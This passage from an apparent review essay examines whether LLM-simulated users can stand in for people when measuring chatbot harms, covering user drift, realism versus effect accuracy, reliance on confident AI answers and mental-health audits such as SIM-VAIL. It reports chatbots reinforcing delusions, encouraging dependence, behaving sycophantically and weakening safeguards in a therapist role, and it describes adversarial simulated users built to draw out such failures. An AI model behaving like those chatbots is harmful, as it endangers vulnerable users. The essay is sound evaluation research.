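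Other successes are harder to interpret. In *LLMs in the Lab*, language models that had seen only a study's pre-registration generated whole datasets that matched the real trials in direction of effect and pattern of statistical significance. But a pre-registration normally states which result the researchers expect, so a model that always produced data supporting the hypothesis would do well on any study whose hypothesis turned out to be right.

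### Simulating particular people

The errors may arise partly because most simulations give the model very little information about the person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tried giving it more. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The same people completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments that other researchers had published. Two weeks later, they answered the questions again. A language model then simulated each person from demographic details, interview transcripts, survey answers or a combination of these.

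Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports the best-known result from the first version of this work, that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. In the revision of November 2026, people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. A program that gave everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%, which is already 75% on the same scale. A score of 85% therefore does not mean that a simulation has captured most of what makes a person different from everyone else. Simulations with only demographic details barely improved on the program, at 60.4%. Interviews raised accuracy to 69.4%, and interviews combined with surveys raised it to 72.8%.

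Using interviews and surveys together helped less with effects, and not at all with choices that had money at stake. Simulations from demographic details exaggerated the effects in the five experiments, and using interviews and surveys together removed 46% of the exaggeration (95% interval 27% to 73%). In the economic games, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the full information, compared with 0.21 when people played again. The simulated players behaved too much like people trying to earn as much as possible. These results are discouraging for research on harm, where the outcome is often an action, such as stopping a medicine or sending money to a stranger.

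Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the general case for simulation in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They think researchers can overcome its main problems and have so far tried only a small fraction of the available methods. One of these problems is lack of diversity. In one game they describe, players choose a number from 11 to 20, receive that many points and get 20 more if their number is exactly one less than their opponent's. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

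Anthis and colleagues also worry that the simulator will be sycophantic, since companies train assistants to be more agreeable than many people are. They suggest asking the model to predict results as an expert would, instead of playing a role. Another challenge is generalising to situations unlike any that researchers have studied. New AI products constantly create such situations, and a model trained before people had used a product has no record of how they reacted to it.

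For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, in which surfacing interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

### How the treatment changes the simulated person

Even a simulator that reproduced exactly how every kind of person reacts could get an effect wrong. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that simulated experiments lack a protection that randomised trials have. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so both groups contain roughly the same mix of people, including in ways that nobody measured. The treatment also can't change who the participants were beforehand.

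A persona prompt such as "a 30-year-old man" fits millions of people. To continue a conversation plausibly, the model has to infer the missing traits from all the preceding text, including the treatment. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one health-coaching agent discusses exercise in technical terms and another keeps to generalities. The simulated man who talks with the first agent may become a serious athlete, while the one who talks with the second may become someone less active. If the second man reports being more satisfied, his agent may have been more helpful, or he may be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this unintended change in who the simulated user is "user drift".

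Let A be the treatment, L the traits stated in the prompt, X the person's full set of traits and Y the outcome. In a randomised trial, the average outcome under treatment a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L),

where the sum covers every kind of person who fits the description. The weights P(X | L) are the same in both arms. A language model instead produces

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L).

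Real people have their traits before the treatment begins, but the model fills in a simulated user's unstated traits after it has processed the treatment. The mix of traits therefore depends on the treatment, and the two arms may simulate different people.

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know which of two chatbots causes more distress. The persona prompt describes a woman who sleeps badly. Chatbot 1 regularly asks whether she feels safe, while chatbot 2 only gives tips about sleep. In reality the choice of chatbot makes no difference: fragile users become distressed 40% of the time and resilient users 10% of the time with either. But questions about safety usually go to people at risk, so the model makes 60% of the users in the first arm fragile, compared with 30% in the second. The distress rates are

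Chatbot 1: 0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 10% = 28%

Chatbot 2: 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%.

The simulation shows a false effect of 9 percentage points, which makes the more careful chatbot appear more harmful. Drift can also hide a real harm. If chatbot 2 actually raised everyone's risk of distress by 9 points, its simulated rate would also be 28%, and the evaluator would see no difference between the chatbots.

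Lin and colleagues show that the simulated effect equals the true effect plus a bias, which is the difference in outcomes that drift alone would cause, averaged over the two treatments. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this bias. The bias resembles that of an observational study in which people choose between two chatbots and fragile people tend to choose the first. Drift could also contribute to the stance gap that Huang measured, if an assistant's disagreement changes what kind of person the simulator plays.

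### Detecting and reducing drift

An evaluator cannot observe all of a simulated user's unstated traits but can ask about some of them. Lin and colleagues use a tool from epidemiology called a negative control outcome, which the treatment cannot affect but which depends on the same hidden traits as the real outcome. For example, a conversation about books does not change a person's race. If simulated users report different races after talking with different agents, the agents were talking with different simulated people.

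The researchers measure the difference with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|,

where Z is the answer to the control question. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both arms and 1 if they never overlap. In the distress example, a good control question would be whether the user had received treatment for anxiety before the conversation. If 50% of fragile users and 10% of resilient ones say yes, the rates are 34% in the first arm and 22% in the second, a distance of 0.12. The share of fragile users differs by 0.30, so this control reveals the drift but understates it. A question unrelated to fragility would reveal nothing. In small samples, on the other hand, chance alone produces some distance even without drift.

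Lin and colleagues tested six models as simulated users, five of them with open weights. The prompts initially gave only age and sex. In one experiment, simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In two others, simulated users asked an AI agent to recommend a book or a film, and the agent had instructions to speak either positively or negatively about a particular title. The simulated users then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, the researchers ran 100 personas 30 times in each arm. They asked the control questions in separate copies of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another.

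Most combinations of model and task showed substantial drift. In the film experiment, the exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the smallest and oldest models. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a consistent person from limited clues. If so, evaluators can't expect the problem to disappear as simulators improve. But the evidence is mixed, because Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in the immigration survey.

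Some of the measured difference in that survey may not be drift. One of the control questions asked about the priority of dealing with terrorism, and a statement about national security could change a real person's answer. Race and citizenship are safer controls because no statement can change them.

The proposed remedy is to specify more traits in the prompt, so that the model invents fewer. The evaluator asks simulated users in both arms about a trait such as religion, picks one of the answers at random, adds it to the persona in both arms and restarts the experiment. Lin and colleagues added two traits at a time, first general ones such as income and education, then answers to 20 questions about the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants.

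In the survey, drift fell over the whole procedure, but for several models it rose at first, when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, then fell when they added religion and the questions about the topic. Researchers who write personas from demographic details alone, as many do, may therefore increase drift. In the conversations about books and films, the procedure reduced drift for many models but had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects also changed during the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

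A stable estimate may still be wrong. Lin and colleagues show that drift exists and that extra traits often reduce it, but they did not compare their results with an experiment on people, so they do not show that the adjusted effects are accurate. Each trait also narrows the range of people in the simulation, which can make them less like the population the evaluator cares about.

### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

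Evaluators rarely have a real effect to compare with the simulated one, since they wouldn't need the simulation if they did. They usually check whether the simulated answers resemble people's answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that resemblance indicates that the simulated effect is accurate.

Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and how much tedious work participants did to have up to eight trees planted. Three older and smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated every participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and political views. Li and Ji converted all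 the outcomes to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the models with two simple regressions that used the same information.

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their average error on treatment effects was about twice the regressions'. For individual answers, the models missed a person's real score by an average of 24.3 to 26.1 points, compared with 23.0 and 23.7 for the regressions (a model-to-regression error ratio of 1.07). For treatment effects, the models' average error was 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions (a ratio of 2.10).

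The regressions had an important advantage over the simulation because Li and Ji fitted them separately to each treatment group, using 80% of the real participants. They need data from an experiment, so they can't replace one. The result still shows that a simulation can match individuals about as well as a method fitted to real data but estimate effects much less accurately.

Realistic answers also did not indicate where the simulated effects were accurate. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three of the ten countries with the most realistic answers were also among the ten with the most accurate effects. Noise in the human data may partly explain this weak relationship. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, there were on average about 80 people per condition in each country. If scores have a standard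 deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the effect in one country is about 4 points, so even a perfect simulation would appear to make errors.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the larger errors Li and Ji found after choosing a prompt for realism. They compared several prompts using only people in the control group, as an evaluator without experimental results would have to do. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers gave the model six real responses from similar people in the same country and condition. In the full experiment, this prompt made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. The error rose most for tree planting, from 16.4 to 36.7 points for Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 for Claude.

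Another prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. It reduced the error in estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations, to an overall average of 5.4 to 5.8 points. It did not consistently make individual answers more realistic, so an evaluator who selected prompts for realism would have had no reason to choose it.

The models may simulate behaviour poorly because they overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with the amount of work they did for trees. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Li and Ji also rewrote a message about the scientific consensus to argue the opposite. The overestimate of its effect on belief shrank by 4.5 points, as one would expect. But edits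 that weakened or reversed messages changed the simulated effects on behaviour in no consistent direction.

In such a simulation, an AI that persuades people to doubt a vaccine would probably seem to stop many of them from getting it, whatever real people did. But the study tested small models without special training on climate change, and newer models may simulate behaviour better. Li and Ji found a similarly inconsistent relationship between a simulation's realism and the accuracy of its effects in two other climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total.

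### Reliance on an AI's answer

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, examined a case closer to chatbot behaviour than climate messages are. In an earlier study called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw a question and the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Overreliance could plausibly lead to harm, because a person who trusts a confident but wrong answer may act on it.

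Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to language models acting as users. In the main comparison, they calculated the probability each model assigned to relying on the answer, and reversed the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first. The table shows two of the four models in that comparison, with reliance rates averaged over the five subjects. The last column shows the average error in the differences between subjects.

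| User | AI sounds certain | AI sounds fairly sure | AI sounds unsure | Certain minus unsure | Error in subject effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 77.3 | 3.5 (expected if repeated) |
| Mistral Small | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 31.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 34.8 | 19.6 |

Mistral Small was the best simulator, but its reliance rates were wrong by 22.5 points on average. Its error in the differences between subjects was 8.3 points, compared with the 3.5 that Wang and Hu would expect between two human studies of the same size. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and no simulator did better than that in the original task. One very small model matched this error by never relying on the AI, which shows that a useless simulator can get a fairly low error when the real effects are small.

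The effect of certainty is more relevant to harm, since developers control how confident their systems sound. The simulators reproduced the direction of this effect but not its size. A confident tone raised reliance by 77 points among people but by only 32 points with Mistral Small, so a company that relied on the simulation would underestimate this effect by more than half. Simulators can also exaggerate differences between topics. When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 6.8 points more often for mathematics than for law, while the difference for Qwen 72B was 53.4 points.

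Wang and Hu also found that a more varied set of personas could make the simulated average more accurate but the simulated effects less accurate, much as the realistic prompt did for Li and Ji. In a second version of the test, they gave Phi-3.5-mini eight descriptions of users who differed in their knowledge of trivia, their habit of checking answers and their use of chatbots. The model's error in reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in subject effects rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

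All the simulators had open weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do better. The original researchers released only 15 average rates from 50 people, without individual decisions or a record of which question appeared with which wording, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct those pairings. Their figure of 3.5 points also assumes that each person's decisions are independent of each other. These limits make small differences between simulators and people uncertain, but they can hardly explain a 45-point gap in the effect of a confident tone.

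### Choosing what to test on people

Simulations exaggerate some effects and understate others, so dividing every result by the same factor won't reliably correct them. GPT-4 roughly doubled effects in survey experiments, but Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes tests of news headlines in which GPT-4o-mini's predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect on clicks. Halving those predictions would have made them less accurate. Statistical methods such as those that Hullman, Broska and colleagues discuss in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) can correct a simulation, but they need some results from people.

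Repeating a simulation does not show whether its results match people's. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which researchers ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with simulated samples. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not equally good at reproducing people's.

A simulation that matches human results in past experiments may have produced them by a different process. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* warns against treating similar outputs as evidence of similar processes. The distinction matters most for new treatments. A model could predict reactions to a political message because its training data contains many similar messages, but have nothing comparable to draw on for six months of conversation with an AI companion.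 Past success still has value, just as a weather forecast can be useful without recreating the atmosphere itself, but forecasters check their predictions against the weather every day.

A more modest use of simulated experiments is to decide which experiments to run on people. Li and Ji recommend this, and the survey evidence supports it, because GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley discusses this as a risk, because a propagandist could use the rankings to choose the most damaging messages. A safety team could rank a model's outputs in the same way to decide which to study first.

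Screening for harm needs a different standard from the one Anthis and colleagues propose for exploratory research. They accept false positives because a later study can reject them. A false negative is the more serious mistake in a safety test, because a harmful chatbot that passes the simulation may reach users without further study. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot and can test five on people. Testing the five that look worst in simulation would make good use of the rankings but would not show whether the other 15 were safe. Testing three of the worst and two chosen at random from the rest would give the developer some chance of finding a harm that the simulator had missed.

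## Simulated vulnerable users in mental-health tests

Simulations can help a developer decide which chatbots to test on people, but researchers cannot run such tests for the most serious harms. No ethics committee would let them send people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot to find out whether it makes them worse. This is the strongest argument for simulating these users.

Waiting for real cases also means that people get hurt. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that companies have tended to improve safety only after someone came to harm. Character.AI, for example, added suicide-prevention features to its companion chatbots after a lawsuit. This is a good reason to want a substitute for the forbidden experiment, but it isn't evidence that a simulation would produce the same result. The most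 direct way to check would be to run the experiment itself, which is ruled out.

### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

The most thorough test of this kind is SIM-VAIL (Simulated Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops). *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to test whether supportive replies can strengthen the process that keeps a person ill. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may ask a chatbot for reassurance, feel better briefly and then need to ask again.

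Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles of the simulated users, combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six intents. A user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve or help with a risky action, give reassurance, become a companion to depend on, play down symptoms, or glorify an extreme state of mind. The profiles excluded direct requests for instructions on suicide, violence or crime, so a chatbot could not fail merely by answering a forbidden question.

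Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 users. It also acted as an auditor, with instructions to stay in character while planning messages likely to draw out a safety failure. A conversation ended when Claude judged that it had found a failure, or after ten turns of one message and one reply each. Each simulated user talked with each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations and 6,329 turns.

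An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. Thirteen of these concerned mental health, such as reinforcing false beliefs, inviting dependence or responding badly to talk of self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn without seeing the rest of the conversation. Most results use one broad dimension, "concerning behaviour".

The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Their replies scored worst when the user wanted glorification, dependence or help with a risky action, and best when the user mainly wanted reassurance. Users with OCD usually received fairly safe replies, but not when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan.

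As a control, Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents, and the chatbots' scores were significantly lower. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a healthy user has no delusion for a chatbot to endorse. But the difference suggests that a test with only healthy users would miss many of the failures.

Newer versions of a chatbot generally scored better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 as both auditor and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's, and they concluded that the shared model family does not explain its lead. But they did not repeat the test for the other eight chatbots, whose scores might also have changed with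 a new auditor. The choice of judge is a smaller concern, because GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 conversations and its overall risk scores correlated at 0.91 with the original ones.

### Rising concern and the question of loops

Concern rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some deteriorated gradually, some deteriorated soon after the first turn, and in others the chatbot's responses worsened and then improved.

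The rise may occur because the chatbot becomes less careful as a conversation develops, or because the auditor presses harder after its first attempts fail. We cannot tell which from the scores alone. Real users are not instructed to look for safety failures, so if the auditor is pressing harder, the rise would be steeper in the test than in ordinary use.

To see what drove the bad replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues changed conversations partway through. They looked for the first reply in each conversation that had a concern score of at least 7 and was followed by another turn. They found one in 518 of the 810 conversations. In one experiment, they replaced the user message before that reply with a calmer version that put less pressure on the chatbot, then had the chatbot reply to both versions. The replies to the calmer version were much less concerning.

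In the other experiment, the researchers kept the user's message the same, replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, and continued the conversation from both versions. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, concern with the safer reply was 0.68 points lower on the next turn and still 0.42 points lower four turns after that. One better reply therefore made later replies somewhat safer, which is useful for developers who want to step in when a conversation starts to go wrong.

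The researchers added both experiments because an anonymous reviewer objected that they had not shown any loops. In a loop, the chatbot's reply changes the user, who then draws a worse reply. The results in the first version of the paper could also be explained by a chatbot that escalates regardless of what the user does. The experiment with calmer messages makes that explanation unlikely, since the chatbot's replies depended on what the user wrote.

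The evidence for the other half of the loop, the chatbot's effect on the user, is much weaker. After the safer reply, the simulated user became only slightly less forceful (a change of −0.12, p = 0.027). The researchers conceded to the reviewer that this behaviour is hard to interpret because the simulated user still had instructions to keep pressing. The chatbot's later replies could also have been safer even if the user had not changed, because the safer reply remained in the conversation and language models tend to continue in the manner of their earlier replies. The reviewer had offered to accept softer wording, such as "suggest", but was satisfied with the new experiments, and the published paper still says that SIM-VAIL "identifies" these loops.

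### What the doctors rated

In the first version of the paper, one psychiatrist, who had also helped design the test, was the only human check on the judge. Another reviewer called this insufficient, so the researchers recruited 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States. The doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, scoring how safe the chatbot's reply was and how realistic the user's message was. The researchers then changed "clinically informed" to "clinically validated" throughout the paper.

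The doctors' safety ratings correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a second doctor. The difference between the two correlations is too small to establish that by itself. Only 104 exchanges had ratings from two doctors, so the 95% interval for the 0.41 correlation runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.56, which includes 0.49.

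If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41 and their errors are independent, even a perfect judge would correlate with a single doctor at only √0.41, or about 0.64. The judge's correlation of 0.49 with a single doctor therefore implies a correlation of about 0.49 / 0.64 = 0.77 with the average of a very large panel of doctors. That is good enough for ranking chatbots over many conversations, but a single score could easily be wrong.

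These correlations reflect the order of the ratings, not their level. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average before comparing the scores, so that strict and lenient doctors would count equally. As a result, the doctors' ratings can't show that a 7 marks the point where a reply becomes dangerous. The researchers also chose similar numbers of exchanges from all ten levels of the judge's scale. The correlations would be lower in ordinary use, where most replies would probably be near the safe end.

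The doctors were not specialists in these illnesses, as far as anyone recorded. Ten gave a specialty or described themselves as non-specialists, and none of them was a psychiatrist. They also worked from an instruction sheet that listed much the same faults as the judge's rubric, including agreement with harmful beliefs and encouragement of dependence. Their agreement with the judge is evidence that both could recognise these faults, but not that the faults make patients worse. (Microsoft AI paid for the rating study, and one of the lead authors works there. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.)

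The first reviewer questioned whether some of the listed faults are always faults. Good therapy for psychosis involves validating a person's emotions and treating unusual experiences as less frightening, and a patient who watches anxiously for signs of relapse may become more likely to have one. Most friends would also reassure someone with OCD. Weilnhammer and colleagues replied that validation and reassurance count as concerning only when they support harmful beliefs or habits, and that chatbots should do better than untrained people. That standard is reasonable for a product with millions of users, but no people answered the same simulated users, so we can't tell from the scores whether talking to a chatbot is riskier than talking to a friend.

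### Realism ratings as evidence

The doctors found the simulated users' messages convincing, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average. They said 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial.

The standard behind these ratings was fairly easy to meet. According to the instruction sheet in the *Peer Review File*, the doctors were told that an AI had written the user's side and were asked whether they could imagine a real person saying it. They saw one message and one reply at a time, with no messages from real patients for comparison. In a stronger test, doctors would try to tell real and simulated messages apart in a mixed set, or would see whole conversations.

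Even perfect results on that stronger test would establish only surface realism, meaning that a person with mania could plausibly write any one of the messages. They would not show how often people with mania write such things to a chatbot (level fidelity) or how those people change after a bad reply (effect fidelity). Weilnhammer and colleagues accept that their simulated users only approximate real patients, and say that they designed them for stress-testing.

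SIM-VAIL therefore supports the claim that these chatbots would reinforce a delusion or encourage dependence, both process harms, when a plausible user pressed them to. It does not show how often real users would receive such replies or whether their condition would worsen.

The researchers go further and call their results a "risk floor", adding that even a modest floor matters with millions of users. The results do show that chatbots can fail in at least these ways, but they don't establish a minimum failure rate, because the test was adversarial. More persistent searches for failures give even higher figures. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), the simulated client revised its approach up to five times, stopping if it found a failure, and it succeeded in 91% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on the model.

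### Short conversations and missing product features

The reviewer who asked about loops also noted that people in some recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, while SIM-VAIL stopped after ten turns. When a conversation ended early, the researchers filled in the missing turns with the last score, so a chatbot that would have recovered on turn nine would still have been scored as dangerous.

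The researchers answered the second point well. They continued the shortened conversations to ten turns and found that the average concern score rose by only 0.23 points. But the test didn't measure what happens by the thousandth message, when a user may have given up other company and a chatbot with memory may have adapted to that user's beliefs. The researchers agreed that longer tests would be better.

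The same reviewer pointed out that SIM-VAIL reached the chatbots through a programming interface. The consumer apps add the company's own instructions to the model, safety filters and, in some cases, a memory of past chats. Filters could make the apps safer than the versions tested, while memory could make them riskier. An outside evaluator can't easily fix this, but a developer could run the same simulated users against the finished product.

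### Scenarios built from reported cases

SIM-VAIL's profiles came from psychiatrists' knowledge of mental illness. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instead started from 18 reported cases in which AI conversations seemed to have contributed to severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the AI had done in each case and what had followed. For each case, it then wrote five new scenarios for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, 2,160 in total.

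The test's 2,160 scenarios are GPT-5's elaborations of 18 real cases. In one case, a 35-year-old man became attached to a chatbot, grieved when the service changed, and turned his anger on his family and the police. In one of the variations, a teenager argues with parents about limits on screen time, and the AI treats the limits as unjust control. Starting from real cases makes the test less dependent on what experts imagine. But the scenarios are not 2,160 separate pieces of evidence about how harm occurs, because they all derive from the same 18 cases, and a researcher with a background in psychology checked only some of them.

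The researchers then wrote the user's side of each conversation to follow published models of how the illness develops. For depression, the user goes from early anxiety and loss of pleasure to a major episode and eventually to chronic illness. Four language models replied, producing 8,640 conversations. GPT-5-mini labelled 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely ("worsens"), 53% as making it less likely ("improves") and 10% as neutral.

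The label "worsens" is GPT-5-mini's prediction about a reply, not an observed decline, since the simulated user was going to decline whatever the chatbot wrote. GPT-5-mini was given the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it would have had trouble recognising a reply that was harmful only because it repeated the previous ten. Because the decline is fixed and no auditor adapts its pressure to the chatbot, all four models are tested on the same deterioration, which makes comparisons between them fairer. In this respect the method is closer to a static benchmark with long prompts than to a simulation of how people react.

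### Simulated patients who relapse and die

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tried to include the missing reaction by simulating patients with alcohol use disorder who attended up to four weekly sessions with an AI therapist. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the patients. Before each reply, it interpreted the therapist's message, updated 1-to-5 ratings of ten psychological states, such as hopelessness and craving, explained the changes, and chose a way for the patient to cope. In one example, hopelessness rises from 4 to 5 because the patient concludes that the therapist ignored their struggle.

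Between sessions, a language model wrote a diary of the patient's week and chose plausible adverse events from ten categories, ranging from shame and relapse to suicide. The researchers ran 30 courses of treatment under each of six conditions. Two were ordinary chatbots, ChatGPT and Character.AI's popular "Psychologist" character. Two were ChatGPT and Gemini, each instructed to use motivational interviewing, an established method for helping people change their drinking. In the fifth, the patient read an official American self-help booklet, *Rethinking Drinking*, in instalments. The sixth was a deliberately cruel therapist, which every patient left after one session. The table covers the other five.

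| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Adverse outcomes per course | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no therapy instructions | 217 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 8.7 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 8.9 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12.1 | 1 |
| Self-help booklet | 489 | 16.3 | 4 |

The table casts doubt on Steenstra and colleagues' description of their simulated patients as effective "harm-detection proxies". There were thirteen suicides in 150 courses of at most four weeks, and at that rate more than two-thirds of patients would die within a year. The simulation clearly reproduces absolute rates of harm very poorly. It might still rank the conditions correctly, but then an official booklet would be more than twice as dangerous as an ordinary chatbot. A simpler explanation is that a model asked to choose plausible adverse events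 for a patient with severe problems will usually choose some, and will choose more when nobody has talked to the patient that week. The simulation also had no untreated patients, so it can't separate harm caused by the booklet from relapses that would have happened anyway.

In one of two checks, the researchers asked each simulated patient to complete standard questionnaires and compared the answers with the traits in its description. For hopelessness, the correlation was 0.97. But the prompt for the questionnaires included those same traits, so the correlation mainly shows that the model could answer consistently with its instructions. The check is useful for finding mistakes, but it does not validate the simulated patients as stand-ins for people who drink too much.

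In the other check, six professionals and three graduate students read transcripts and diaries from 30 first sessions and gave an average realism score of 3.77 out of 5. The diaries and adverse events scored highest, at 4.27. One reviewer found a suicide attempt after a harmful session very realistic. But a well-written diary can make almost any bad outcome seem believable, and the reviewers did not estimate how many such patients would have attempted suicide.

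The simulation did identify the cruel therapist, but this is an easy test, like spotting a model altered to stop refusing requests. Comparing the two versions of ChatGPT is harder and more relevant to developers. The version with therapy instructions had 67% more adverse outcomes, and Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist weakened the model's ordinary safeguards. User drift could produce the same result if a formal therapy session led the simulator to portray a sicker patient, although the detailed descriptions make this less likely.

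The transcripts are stronger evidence than the outcome counts. In one, a patient describes the mind as a torture machine powered by the heart, and the Character.AI chatbot calls this an excellent metaphor and develops it. In another, the chatbot accepts the patient's comparison of themselves to a broken tool. The researchers write that the chatbot contributed directly to a simulated patient's suicide, but this adds nothing, because another model call produced the suicide. They make a better argument elsewhere, that a chatbot which behaves this way with a simulated patient could do so with a real one, even if the simulated patient is unrealistic. That argument doesn't depend on the simulated suicides, and it would be a good reason to delay a release.

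### Clinicians as interviewers and as patients

The realism ratings for SIM-VAIL and the simulated drinkers came from people who read finished text. For *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients, which is a harder test because an interviewer can ask unexpected questions.

SimAI represents each patient as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events that affect one another. For instance, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about problems, which increases isolation and then anxiety. One model builds the network from a patient's profile, and another speaks as the patient. During training, the first model reconstructs the network from the conversation, and the second is rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original. The networks are based on 516 published psychotherapy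 cases.

Each participant described a patient with a condition they knew well, then interviewed each of four simulators for 15 minutes without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average authenticity score (4.60 out of 5) but scored only 3.87 for staying in its role, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative. The researchers suggest that more varied behaviour can look less consistent. This may be acceptable when training clinicians, but it is a drawback when comparing two chatbots, because a difference in outcomes might come from the simulated patient rather than the chatbot.

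Li and colleagues state that their ratings of perceived realism do not establish that the networks match what produces behaviour in real patients. The training method can't establish this either, because it rewards agreement between a conversation and a network that a language model built.

Clinicians can also play vulnerable users, as psychologists did in a study by Nicholls and colleagues (2026). Li and colleagues used that study's scoring method in their own test. They gave three chatbots long earlier conversations with 42 simulated users and then continued the conversations. GPT-4o had the highest risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbots' failures, which included agreeing with harmful reasoning and giving bad advice about what to do next, resembled those the psychologists had found.

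This resemblance is some evidence of convergent validity, since the patients came from different sources. The evidence would be stronger if the two studies had used different scoring methods and if the comparison had covered how often each failure occurred. Psychologists who have treated people with delusions can imitate how they talk and notice subtle mistakes in a chatbot's replies. But role-play is slow and expensive, and Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that human testers may settle into a few stereotyped strategies. A developer could reasonably use psychologists to find new kinds of failure and simulated users to check for them in every new version of a chatbot.

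Steenstra and colleagues argue that role-play has a deeper problem because the person playing the patient isn't really affected and so can't be harmed. They cite research on clinical training, where actors have long played patients, and report that no study has shown that such assessments can detect or predict harm from treatment. They present this as a reason to use patients simulated by language models instead. But a language model is also playing a part, and it has no drinking problem that could get worse. If decades of work with human actors have not shown that a played patient can predict harm, those who say a language model can do so need to provide evidence.

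## Experiments that measure effects on people

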